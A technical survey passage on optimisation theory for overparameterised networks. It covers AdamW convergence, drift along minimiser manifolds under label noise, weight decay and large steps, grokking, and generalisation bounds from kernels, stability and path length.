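Weight decay breaks this condition by adding a velocity −λθ, which pulls the parameters towards zero even at an exact fit. AdamW applies this pull separately from the preconditioned gradient. Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, published in November, study the equations

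dθ/dt = −m/(ε + √v) − λθ, dm/dt = α(∇L − m), dv/dt = β(S(θ) − v),

where operations on vectors act entry by entry and S(θ) is the mean of the squared gradients over random batches. (Their full equations also include Adam's correction for starting the averages at zero, which fades with time.) At rest, the parameters satisfy

∇L + λDθ = 0,

where D is diagonal with entries ε + √Sᵢ. The resting points therefore generally lie off the minimiser manifold.

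Their main theorem assumes a critical-manifold hypothesis, which requires each connected component of the set where ∇L = 0 to be a smooth manifold without boundary. The Hessian must have the same number k of zero eigenvalues at every point of a component, and any bounded region can meet only finitely many components. Unlike the Morse-Bott property, which makes k equal to the dimension of the component, the hypothesis allows flat directions that are not tangent to it.

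If λ is positive and small enough, and some further assumptions hold, the full state (θ, m, v) approaches a k-dimensional manifold. This manifold is locally invariant, meaning that a trajectory starting in its interior stays on it for at least a short time. The theorem does not guarantee that the state approaches a single point of the manifold. A separate result shows that the eventual distance from θ to the set where ∇L = 0 is at most proportional to λ, provided that the PL inequality and the error bound hold near every point of that set, with L* replaced by the loss at that point.

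Wang and Ning prove convergence to a point when the points with ∇L = 0 are isolated and k is at most 1. The invariant manifold is then a short curve or a single point, and a trajectory confined there cannot circle as it could in two dimensions. Their counterexample is a strictly convex loss with three parameters and a unique minimum at (1, 1, 1). The loss grows quadratically in one direction and like the fourth power of distance in the perpendicular plane, so k = 2. For a suitable S and starting point, θ stays bounded but does not converge, however small λ is.

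The motion comes from the term λDθ. Weight decay alone pulls straight towards the origin, but D scales each coordinate by its own gradient statistics, which vary with θ. The resulting force need not be the gradient of any function, so it can push the parameters around in a circle. Near the minimum, the loss is too flat in the plane for its gradient to stop this motion. In simulations, the parameters traced nearly closed loops.

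These results do not carry over directly to a network that fits its data exactly. The theorems assume that every entry of S is positive, but at an exact fit the gradient of every example vanishes and S = 0. They also assume that the loss tends to infinity in every direction, which fails for the two-parameter network because the loss is zero along the whole curve ab = 1, which extends to infinity. The theorem on convergence to a point requires isolated points, which excludes minimiser manifolds of positive dimension. It therefore remains open whether the parameters converge to a point when AdamW runs near such a manifold, even without random batches or large steps.

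## Movement along the manifold after the data are fitted

Gradient flow stops when it reaches the minimiser manifold, with or without a preconditioner, because the gradient is zero everywhere on it. In practical training, the parameters often keep moving along the manifold for far longer than they took to reach it. Gradient noise, weight decay and large steps can each cause this. Their push along the manifold is usually weak compared with the pull of the loss towards it, but its effect accumulates because the loss is constant along the manifold.

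### Separating fast motion from slow motion

Let Φ(θ) be the point that gradient flow would reach from θ. All points on a trajectory of the flow lead to the same endpoint, so Φ(θ) changes only when something other than the loss gradient moves θ. Tracking Φ(θ) therefore separates the slow motion along the manifold from the fast motion towards it. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) uses this idea to analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

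The argument requires Φ to be twice differentiable near the manifold. Li, Wang and Arora establish this by assuming that the Morse-Bott property holds and that gradient flow from any nearby point converges to the manifold.

In the two-parameter network, the conserved quantity a² − b² plays the role of Φ. A gradient descent step replaces a with a − ηeb and b with b − ηea, where e is the error at that step. Expanding the squares gives an exact rule:

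new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (a² − b²).

If e quickly shrinks to zero, a² − b² hardly changes. If something keeps e away from zero, a² − b² continues to shrink. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so it then falls towards its minimum of 2, at a = b = 1. (Here sharpness means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which equals the trace because there is only one nonzero eigenvalue.)

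### SGD with noisy labels

The best-understood noise is artificial random noise that the training procedure adds afresh to the labels at every step. In the two-parameter network, if the target is 1 + σ or 1 − σ with equal probability, e² stays close to σ² even when the network fits the clean example exactly, and a² − b² is multiplied by about 1 − η²σ² per step.

With η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and the start (2, 0), the error halves about every 16 steps until only the noise is left. Halving a² − b² from 4 to 2 then takes about 28,000 steps and lowers the sharpness from 4.47 to 2.83. The number of steps is on the order of 1/η in the fast phase and 1/η² in the slow phase.

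The same thing happens in larger networks. Label noise of variance σ² gives the gradient a noise covariance of σ²H, where H = JᵀJ is the Hessian on the manifold. In a normal direction with curvature h, each step removes a fraction ηh of the current displacement and adds noise of variance η²σ²h. The two effects balance when the displacement has a variance of about ησ²/2, whatever the value of h. The parameters therefore hover around the manifold in a cloud that is equally wide in every normal direction. The average loss over this cloud is

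½ Σ h × ησ²/2 = ¼ησ² tr(H).

This average is lower where the trace of H is smaller, so the gradients have a small average component along the manifold. Per step, SGD drifts by

−¼η²σ² ∇tr(H),

where the gradient includes only the tangent directions.

Blanc and colleagues discovered this drift in 2020, but their analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps. Over that many steps, the parameters move a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η → 0. The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora covers on the order of η⁻² steps, long enough for the parameters to move substantially. When time is measured in units of 1/η² steps, the distribution of SGD's position converges, as η → 0, to that of the solution of a stochastic differential equation on the manifold.

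The equation allows any noise covariance. Noise in the tangent directions makes the parameters move randomly along the manifold, while noise in the normal directions produces a drift. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the drift pushes the parameters towards a smaller product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. Label noise has no tangent component, so the limit is a deterministic flow that lowers tr(H).

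With clean labels and squared loss, the noise disappears at an exact fit, and the drift disappears with it. The label-noise results therefore do not explain why ordinary SGD would keep moving once it fits clean data exactly.

### Where the drift ends

A flow that lowers tr(H) could still get stuck at a poor stationary point, but Li, Wang and Arora show that this does not happen for a linear model with weights wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². When every input coordinate is 1 or −1, the trace on the manifold is 4Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). Its smallest possible value for given weights w is 4Σ|wᵢ|, so the drift tends towards weights with a small sum of absolute values. Minimising this sum is a standard way to find sparse solutions.

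If the true weight vector has d entries, κ of them nonzero, SGD with label noise can recover it from on the order of κ log d examples. Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts from weights so large that the tangent kernel barely changes. The proof for SGD uses a second PL inequality to show that the slow flow converges.

In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and all output weights fixed at one. A typical activation function is x³ + νx with ν > 0. The training inputs must be linearly independent, which gives J full rank and makes the zero-loss set a manifold.

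From any starting point and with a small enough step size, SGD with label noise then gets close to the lowest tr(H) on the manifold in about 1/(η²σ²) steps, up to logarithmic factors. At the minimum, all neurons receive the same weighted sum on any given training example, so they all compute the same feature. The proof shows that the trace falls at a guaranteed rate while it is away from its stationary points and is convex along the manifold near them, without assuming a PL inequality for the trace. In experiments with more examples than input dimensions, which the theorem does not cover, the neurons formed a few clusters instead of one.

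### Why Adam lowers a different quantity

SGD preconditioned with a constant matrix P is ordinary SGD in the coordinates P^(−1/2)θ, where the Hessian is P^(1/2)HP^(1/2). With label noise, preconditioned SGD therefore lowers the sharpness measure tr(PH) instead of tr(H). For the two-parameter network and P = diag(1, 4), tr(PH) is b² + 4a². On the positive branch of ab = 1, this is smallest at about (a, b) = (0.71, 1.41) instead of at (1, 1), where tr(H) is smallest.

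Adam's preconditioner depends on the position on the manifold. Under label noise, the running average vᵢ of squared gradients settles near σ²Hᵢᵢ, so without damping Pᵢᵢ = 1/√vᵢ is close to 1/(σ√Hᵢᵢ). At each moment, the drift lowers tr(PH) = Σ PᵢᵢHᵢᵢ as if P were fixed. The gradient of this sum with P held fixed is

Σ ∇Hᵢᵢ/(σ√Hᵢᵢ) = (2/σ) ∇ Σ √Hᵢᵢ.

The drift can therefore stop only where Σ√Hᵢᵢ is stationary along the manifold. Li, Wen and Lyu derive this measure in their paper on Adam, writing it as tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)). The corresponding measure for SGD is Σ Hᵢᵢ.

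For the two-parameter network, the measures are |a| + |b| for Adam and a² + b² for SGD, and both are smallest at a = b = 1 on the positive branch. Their minimisers differ for the model f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ trained on x = (1, 1) with target 1. The solutions form the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, and the diagonal entries of H are 4u₁² and 4u₂². SGD's measure is 4 everywhere on the circle, so SGD does not drift in any particular direction along it. Adam's measure is 2(|u₁| + |u₂|), which is 2.83 at (0.71, 0.71) and 2 at (1, 0), so Adam drifts towards solutions that use a single input.

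Under the PL inequality, Li, Wen and Lyu show that Adam brings the loss to within order η of its minimum in about (1/η) log(1/η) steps, with high probability. They then assume the Morse-Bott property, under which the minimisers form a smooth manifold with a Hessian of constant rank, and follow Adam along this manifold for on the order of 1/η² steps. Momentum does not affect the measure of sharpness that Adam reduces there. If the damping constant is much larger than √vᵢ, the preconditioner is nearly a multiple of the identity and Adam reduces the same measure as SGD.

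The theory requires the running average v to change very slowly. If v keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each step, 1 − β₂ must be of order η² so that the preconditioner changes as fast as the parameters drift. At the common settings η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, however, 1 − β₂ is 1,000 times η². The analysis also leaves out weight decay.

### Where Adam's preference helps and hurts

Li, Wen and Lyu tested the prediction on the sparse linear model with weights wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². In this model SGD favours solutions with a small Σ|wᵢ|, while Adam favours those with a small Σ√|wᵢ|, which is a stronger bias towards sparsity. The true weight vector had 10,000 entries, 50 of them nonzero. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined more gradually as the training set grew.

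To check that the preconditioner was responsible, they replaced √v in Adam's update with vᵖ for various exponents p. The predicted measure is then Σ Hᵢᵢ^(1−p), which approaches SGD's measure as p goes to zero. Even a small positive p produced the abrupt recovery.

Adam had a higher test error than SGD, despite a similar training error, when a product of two or five weight matrices was trained to fit noisy linear measurements of a low-rank matrix. Adam lowered Σ√Hᵢᵢ sharply, as predicted, while tr(H) stayed high. Earlier theory links a small tr(H) in this problem to a small nuclear norm, which favours low rank. The sum Σ√Hᵢᵢ depends on the individual diagonal entries of H and therefore on the choice of coordinate axes. Minimising it favours solutions that are sparse along those axes, and a low-rank matrix need not be sparse.

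### Weight decay

Weight decay causes movement along the manifold without any noise. Consider the flow

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ,

where λ is the strength of the decay. In the two-parameter network, a² − b² then decays exactly like e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.001, the flow from (2, 0) comes close to fitting the example within a few units of time, but a² − b² takes 347 units to halve. In this network the squared norm of the parameters is a² + b², which is also the sharpness on the manifold, so weight decay and label noise push in the same direction. When training uses both with a small step size η, weight decay has the larger effect if λ exceeds ησ²/2.

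*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves a general version of this result. In the fast phase, which covers any fixed length of time independent of λ, the path with decay approaches the path without it as λ → 0. The slow phase appears at times of order 1/λ. When time is measured in units of 1/λ, the path approaches a flow that starts at Φ(θ₀), the endpoint of the flow without decay, and stays on the manifold, moving in the tangent direction that reduces the parameter norm fastest.

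The proof again tracks Φ(θ), which the loss gradient leaves unchanged. Φ(θ) therefore moves only because of the term −λθ, projected onto the tangent directions. The theorem assumes the Morse-Bott property, with a single positive lower bound on the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues along the manifold. This assumption makes Φ smooth enough for the proof and ensures that the loss gradient keeps returning the parameters to the manifold as they drift.

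Musat independently proves a similar result for zero-loss solutions and gives a short argument that the loss stays small. The flow never raises L + ½λ‖θ‖², so if it starts at an exact solution θ₀, the loss never exceeds ½λ‖θ₀‖².

On a curved manifold, the slow flow can stop at a local minimum of the norm or at another stationary point instead of reaching the solution with the smallest norm overall.

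With a preconditioner P, the result depends on how the algorithm applies weight decay. If the decay acts directly on the parameters, as in AdamW, and P is constant, then changing coordinates to P^(−1/2)θ reduces the problem to the one above. The slow flow therefore lowers θᵀP⁻¹θ. For the two-parameter network with P = diag(1, 4), it ends near (0.71, 1.41). If P also multiplies the decay term, the stationary points are those of L + ½λ‖θ‖² for any P, and the flow ends near (1, 1).

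### Grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training data almost perfectly while still doing badly on test data, and much later its test performance improves sharply. Researchers first described it in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

Musat's smallest example is a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that should learn to add two numbers from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1), and gradient flow moves them to (0, 2), which fits the example but gives the wrong sum for most other inputs. Weak weight decay then moves them slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to a point near (1, 1), the weights that give correct addition. If the test inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the mean squared test error in the slow phase is about 2e^(−2λt). This error stays near 2 until t is of order 1/λ, long after the training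 error has become small.

A larger experiment in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* shows the same two phases. The task was to reconstruct a 20 by 20 matrix of rank three from half its entries, using two factors with ten columns each and λ = 0.001. The training loss was close to zero by about time 1. All but three singular values of the reconstruction began to shrink from about time 100, and the reconstruction matched the true matrix by about time 10,000. Musat also trained small networks on modular addition and compared each parameter update with the direction along the manifold that reduces the norm fastest. The updates aligned most closely with this direction while the test loss was falling.

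But the theorem makes no assumption about the test data and does not imply that a smaller norm gives better predictions. If the true rule in the addition example were y = 2x₂, the model would be right at (0, 2), and the same drift would make it wrong.

Some movement along the manifold does not change predictions. In the two-parameter network, every point on the curve ab = 1 represents the same function, so drift along the curve cannot produce grokking. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, divides the tangent directions of a linear model into those that change outputs somewhere in the data distribution and those that do not. Only movement in the first kind of direction can contribute to a delayed fall in test loss.

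Kim also calculates the delay for gradient descent with momentum. If β is the fraction of the previous step that carries over into the next and the decay is part of the gradient, the slow phase takes about

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

steps for each reduction of the remaining displacement by a factor of e. The factor 1 − β appears because momentum repeats the effect of each gradient over later steps. Decay applied directly to the parameters gets no such boost and takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, ten times as many when β = 0.9. In experiments on modular addition, the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes.

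This supports the view that weight decay sets the timescale of grokking in these experiments, but several features remain unexplained. Kim's theory predicts a gradual fall in test loss, while test accuracy often jumps. The theory also treats the relevant directions as fixed, although networks can learn new features during the slow phase. Grokking can also occur in classification without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* excludes classifiers that separate their training classes perfectly, because their parameters grow without limit when there is no decay.

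### Steps too large for the curvature

Gradient descent with a large step size η can move the parameters along the manifold even without noise or weight decay. Where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, a small error changes sign and grows at each step, so gradient descent generally cannot converge there. In the two-parameter network the sharpness is at least 2, so every solution is unstable when η exceeds 1.

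With η = 0.5, solutions with sharpness above 4 are unstable. Gradient flow from (2, 0) converges to a solution with sharpness 4.47, which is therefore unstable for gradient descent. Gradient descent moves from (2, 0) to (2, 1), then to (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.75). The loss is 0.5 at the first three points and 0.008 at the fourth. Over the same steps, a² − b² falls from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and 1.69, according to its update rule. The iterates then converge to about (1.46, 0.68), where the sharpness is 2.61.

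MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, analyse this mechanism near the manifold for a single training equation. At a distance x from the manifold, the gradient has a tangent component of about ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness along the manifold. Each step therefore performs a small gradient step on the sharpness, of size ½ηx². This is the same second-order effect that drives the label-noise drift, but here x² comes from oscillation across the valley. In suitable coordinates, and with s for the sharpness, the oscillation follows approximately

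x ← (1 − ηs)x + x³.

The cubic term limits the growth of the oscillation when ηs is slightly above 2. The long-run behaviour depends on how the step size compares with 2 divided by the lowest sharpness on the manifold, which is 1 for the two-parameter network.

| Step size in the two-parameter network | Long-run behaviour near the flattest solution |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any initial instability ends after finitely many steps. The iterates then converge linearly to a solution that is generally not the flattest. |
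| Exactly 1 | The iterates converge to the flattest solution, and their distance from it shrinks like 1/√k after k steps. |
| Slightly above 1 | The iterates converge linearly to a cycle of two points around the flattest solution, and the loss stays above zero. |

For example, when η = 1.05, the cycle alternates between a = b ≈ 1.09 and a = b ≈ 0.87. The two time scales are less clearly separated than for noise or weight decay, because the speed along the manifold depends on the current size of the oscillation. For a step size below the critical value, the bound on the length of the unstable phase is proportional to 1/x₀², where x₀ is the initial size of the oscillation. A small initial oscillation can therefore take many steps to bring the sharpness below 2/η.

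The usual PL argument relies on every step lowering the loss, so it does not apply while the steps are unstable. MacDonald and colleagues instead use the geometry of the manifold. They assume that J is nonzero at every solution, which gives the loss the Morse-Bott property and lets them describe nearby points by a position on the manifold and a distance from it. They also assume that the sharpness is strongly convex along the manifold around its flattest point. They prove that this second assumption holds when the target is nonzero and the model is a product of any number of scalar parameters, which includes the two-parameter network.

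### Several outputs and surfaces of flattest solutions

A theory for one training equation cannot describe training on a realistic dataset. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, extend the theory to any number n of equations, assuming that J has full rank at every solution, which gives n normal directions. Near the flattest solutions, gradient descent oscillates as before along the normal direction with the largest curvature and contracts quickly along the others, where the curvature is lower. This separation requires the largest Hessian eigenvalue to be strictly greater than the second largest.

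With several outputs, the flattest solutions often form a continuum rather than an isolated point. Suppose two 2 by 2 weight matrices must multiply to a given invertible matrix with two different singular values. The parameter space has eight dimensions, the solutions form a four-dimensional manifold, and the flattest solutions form a two-dimensional surface within it. MacDonald and Vidal therefore use the Morse-Bott property twice. The loss must curve upwards in every direction normal to the solution manifold, and the sharpness, restricted to that manifold, must curve upwards in every direction normal to the surface of flattest solutions. They prove that products of two or more matrices have both properties if the layers are wide enough and the target matrix has full rank and a single largest singular value.

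All three types of long-run behaviour carry over, except that convergence is to the surface of flattest solutions instead of a single point. The 2026 paper also corrects a mistake in the 2025 proof of the change of coordinates. The corrected coordinates are less smooth than originally assumed, so the result for the critical step size needed a new proof.

A constant preconditioner changes which solutions count as flat, because stability then depends on the largest eigenvalue of PH. For the two-parameter network with P = diag(1, 4), this eigenvalue is b² + 4a², which is at least 4 on ab = 1. Every solution is therefore unstable for step sizes above 0.5, and the flattest positive solution is again at about (0.71, 1.41). The theorems do not cover preconditioners that change during training, such as Adam's.

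The theorems also apply only when training starts close to the flattest solutions. MacDonald and Vidal do not believe their results explain why the sharpness of neural networks rises to about 2/η during training or why it then stays there, except at the very end, when the parameters are already close to the flattest solutions.

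## What the theory does and does not explain about generalisation

Generalisation is a network's performance on data it did not train on. Every exact solution has the same training loss, so a proof that training converges to one of them does not by itself show how well the network generalises. The PL argument for wide networks is also limited because it would hold equally well if the labels were meaningless.

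The tangent kernel K depends on the training inputs and the parameters, but not on the labels. The labels affect the guarantee only through the starting errors, which set the initial loss L₀ and the radius √(2L₀/μ) within which the PL inequality has to hold. If a network with one output starts at zero on every training input and the labels are all 1 or −1, then L₀ = n/2 for every labelling. So if the wide-network theorem guarantees that training fits correctly labelled photographs, it also guarantees that training fits the same photographs with randomly assigned labels, at the same rate and with the same radius.

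### Fitting random labels

Real networks do fit random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the optimiser's settings. The training set has 50,000 images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows runs without weight decay or data augmentation.

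| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference between true and random labels either. Weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

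A theorem whose assumptions hold for both the true labels and random labels cannot guarantee low test error, because that conclusion would be false for the random labels. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to use some property of the labels.

Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. Networks also began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are farther apart than photographs of the same category. This agrees with the kernel picture, in which similar inputs with different labels produce errors that decay slowly.

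### Labels that suit the kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, take the labels into account. They study a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output, fixed output weights and small starting weights, so that K stays close to a fixed matrix. As in a linear model, the network quickly fits labels that lie mostly along the eigenvectors of that matrix with large eigenvalues. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, true labels lay mostly along those eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors.

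The eigenvalues and the projections vᵢ · y also determine how far the parameters travel. The distance from start to end is close to √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ.

The PL bound on the path length, ‖y‖/√λ_min(K), is the worst case of this, with all the labels along the slowest eigenvector. If the parameters stay close to their starting values, the network can only represent a limited class of functions, and Arora and colleagues bound how well that class can match random signs. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output does, the expected test loss is then at most

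√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n),

plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

This bound passes the random-label test. If the inputs have length one, every diagonal entry of K is ½, so the eigenvalues sum to n/2. For random labels of 1 and −1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of the 1/λᵢ, which is then at least 2n. The quantity under the square root is therefore at least 4 on average, which makes the bound uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

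In contrast, when the labels are a linear function β · x, √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3‖β‖ however many examples there are. If ‖β‖ = 1, the bound's main term falls to 0.1 at 1,800 examples. For the fourth power of β · x, the corresponding limit is 12, and the main term falls to 0.1 at 28,800 examples. When Arora and colleagues mixed true and random labels in varying proportions, the main term followed the trend of the measured test error.

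*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) assumes that the labels align with the kernel so that (vᵢ · y)² = cλᵢ² for some constant c. Then yᵀK⁻¹y is c times the trace of K, and the main term becomes √(2c tr(K)/n). The paper states its bound without the square root, but its proof does not justify removing it. For labels of 1 and −1 and inputs of length one, the main term equals √c, where c = n/Σλᵢ². If the largest eigenvalue is a fixed fraction of n, the bound falls like 1/√n.

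The main weakness of this approach is the width it needs. Arora and colleagues' result on training speed requires a width that grows at least like n⁷. At such widths the features stay nearly fixed, so the bound cannot account for any benefit from learning better features during training.

### What stability bounds say about exact fits

A training method is stable if leaving out one example hardly changes the result. If the network predicts an example almost as well without training on it, its training and test losses must be close on average. In *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) use the PL inequality to prove stability for any algorithm that converges to a global minimiser.

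The core of the argument is short when an exact fit exists. Let θ′ be a parameter setting that fits every example except one. The total loss at θ′ is then the loss on the left-out example, and the whole gradient comes from that example too. If no single example's gradient is longer than G, the PL inequality gives

loss on the left-out example ≤ G²/(2μ).

The general theorem gives a stability bound of 2G²/(m(N − 1)), where N is the number of examples and m is the PL constant of the average loss. If μ is the PL constant of the summed loss, then m = μ/N and the bound is close to 2G²/μ. If the loss satisfies only quadratic growth, but reaches zero and never exceeds c, the bound becomes 2G√(c/μ).

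More data therefore helps only if μ grows with N. In linear regression with a fixed number of parameters and many more examples than parameters, μ typically grows in proportion to N. In an overparameterised network, each new example adds a row and a column to K, and this cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of K at a given θ.

For a network with one output, the argument in fact becomes empty. If rᵢ is the error on the left-out example, its loss is ½rᵢ² and its squared gradient is rᵢ²Kᵢᵢ. The PL inequality at θ′ then reduces to

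Kᵢᵢ ≥ μ.

This holds if μ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K, since no diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix is below its smallest eigenvalue. The inequality places no limit on rᵢ. For the same reason, G²/(2μ) is at least the largest loss on any training example in the region considered, including the loss before training.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Learning with Gradient-Dominated Objective Functions* (Lei and Ying, 2021) replaces G with an upper bound ℓ on the curvature of each example's loss. A nonnegative loss with curvature at most ℓ has a squared gradient of at most 2ℓ times the loss. The argument above then shows that the loss on the left-out example is at most ℓ/μ times itself, so it must be zero if ℓ < μ.

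Lei and Ying's main theorem requires ℓ ≤ μ/4 in the notation used here. The expected test loss then exceeds the lowest possible average training loss by at most 16ℓ/μ times that minimum, plus a term proportional to the gap between the final training loss and the minimum. When an exact fit exists, zero training loss implies zero expected test loss. They conclude that overfitting never happens under these conditions and that fitting the data exactly helps generalisation.

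The condition on ℓ is much stronger than it looks, because it effectively requires any exact fit to the other examples to predict the left-out one. A network that has memorised random labels cannot satisfy it. Nor can any single-output network whose μ comes from a positive smallest eigenvalue of K, because in that case ℓ ≥ Kᵢᵢ ≥ μ.

The theorem is more useful when a model has few parameters and plenty of data. Lei and Ying checked a condition of this type on IJCNN, a standard classification dataset. The relevant ratio, which has to be below ¼, was too large for small subsets but fell to about 0.001 for large ones. A simple classifier with a PL loss showed no overfitting after 100 passes through the data.

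Under a PL condition, *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) improves the rate to about 1/N². But the faster rate helps little for overparameterised networks if the PL constant of the average loss shrinks as N grows.

Stronger forms of stability, which compare the loss on every possible input, are harder to establish when the minimisers form a manifold. Replacing one training example moves the manifold slightly, but training might then end at a distant point on it. Charles and Papailiopoulos rule this out by assuming that, of all the minimisers for one dataset, training reaches the one closest to the minimiser it reaches for the other. They call this assumption "extremely strict" and note that it generally fails when there are infinitely many minimisers.

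In a small network constructed so that its loss has two separate valleys, replacing one training example can send gradient descent into the other valley. The loss on some input then changes by at least ½, however large the dataset. SGD with a suitable step size is stable on the same network, because the first example it samples determines the valley, and that example usually belongs to both datasets.

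### Bounds from the length of the path

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality*, use a more flexible inequality and require it only along the training path. Their Uniform-LGI condition is

‖∇L‖ ≥ c(L − L_min)^a, with ½ ≤ a < 1,

where L_min is the lowest loss on the path. The PL inequality is the case a = ½ and c = √(2μ). If the loss falls from L₀ to zero, the parameters end within a distance

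R = L₀^(1−a)/(c(1 − a))

of their starting point. For a = ½ this is the familiar √(2L₀/μ).

As in the work of Arora and colleagues, a short path limits the functions that the network can reach. For a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons trained on N examples, the bound on the test loss consists of a term for the remaining training loss, a term of about 4R²/√N, and a term of about 3B√(3m/N), where B is the largest possible loss. The last term alone exceeds B unless m is below N/27, so with 10,000 examples the bound can be informative only for networks with at most 370 hidden neurons. Such a network can still be heavily overparameterised, since 300 hidden neurons taking the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input have more than 900,000 weights.

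Constants measured along the path do change with the labels. When Liu, Yang and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in two CIFAR-10 classes, c fell and a rose, both of which worsen the bound. But they could measure these constants only after training the network, and they calculated the bound only up to an unknown constant factor. They call the bound non-vacuous because it decreases as N grows, but this does not show that it ever falls below the loss of a trivial predictor.

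In the high-dimensional linear regression example of Liu, Yang and colleagues, the bound on the squared test error is too loose to be informative. The inputs have length at most one and independent entries with mean zero, the true weights have bounded norm, and N grows in proportion to the input dimension. The bound is of order 1/√N, but the labels have a mean square of at most order 1/N, so always predicting zero gives a smaller error than the bound guarantees. For very wide networks, Liu, Yang and colleagues instead use a kernel bound of the kind Arora and colleagues use.

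### Whether preconditioning helps on new data

In linear regression, the choice of preconditioner P can produce any prediction for an input outside the span of the training inputs. A good choice depends on the noise in the labels and on the function to be learned. Amari and colleagues separate these two effects by dividing the error into variance, which comes from label noise, and bias, which is the rest.

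Natural gradient with the Fisher matrix of the whole data distribution gives the lowest variance. When the flow starts from zero, its endpoint depends linearly on the labels, so label noise adds a term that exactly fits the noise values alone. Of all such terms, natural gradient gives the one with the smallest mean squared output on new inputs. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and input variances of ¼ and 1, an error of ε in the label adds 0.125ε² to the mean squared test error under natural gradient and 0.17ε² under gradient flow.

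Bias depends on the true weights. If they vary from problem to problem with mean zero and covariance matrix C, the best linear estimate of them from noiseless labels is

CXᵀ(XCXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This is the endpoint of preconditioned gradient flow with P = C. Gradient flow therefore gives the lowest bias if the true weights have no preferred direction. Natural gradient gives the lowest bias if C is the inverse of the input covariance, which means the largest weights tend to belong to the inputs that vary least.

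Amari and colleagues also consider targets that depend partly on features the model cannot observe. If those features are independent of the observed ones and act linearly, they have the same effect as extra label noise, which favours natural gradient. All of these results require the input covariance of the whole distribution. In linear regression, Gauss-Newton computed from the training set converges to the same point as gradient flow, so the two generalise equally well at convergence.

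Preconditioning can still hurt generalisation if training stops before convergence. Suppose one error component has a kernel eigenvalue of 1 and consists of signal, while another has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and consists of label noise. After 5 units of time, gradient flow has fitted 99.3% of the signal and 4.9% of the noise, while Gauss-Newton flow has fitted 99.3% of both. Gauss-Newton flow speeds up the slow directions that make the PL constant small, so stopping early no longer limits how much noise is fitted. If the slow component is signal, fitting it faster is an advantage.

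In *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*, Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) tested Gauss-Newton in nonlinear networks without the approximations that usually make it practical. They used networks built from reversible layers, which let them calculate a right inverse of the Jacobian exactly, with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient step. They trained models of up to 147 million parameters on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

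Exact Gauss-Newton generalised worse than gradient descent and similar methods. With random batches, even the training loss soon stopped improving. Each step fitted the current batch very well, but the change did not carry over to other batches. The tangent kernel hardly changed during training, and the internal representations stayed close to their random starting values. The convergence proofs for wide networks rely on a nearly constant kernel, but in these experiments the networks whose kernels stayed nearly constant also failed to learn useful features.

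A Jacobian with more columns than rows has many right inverses, and Buffelli and colleagues use one other than the standard pseudoinverse. They prove that in the limit of small steps, every right inverse produces the same training errors over time. The theorem does not extend to new inputs, because different right inverses move the parameters differently along the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. It therefore does not show that the pseudoinverse would generalise equally badly.

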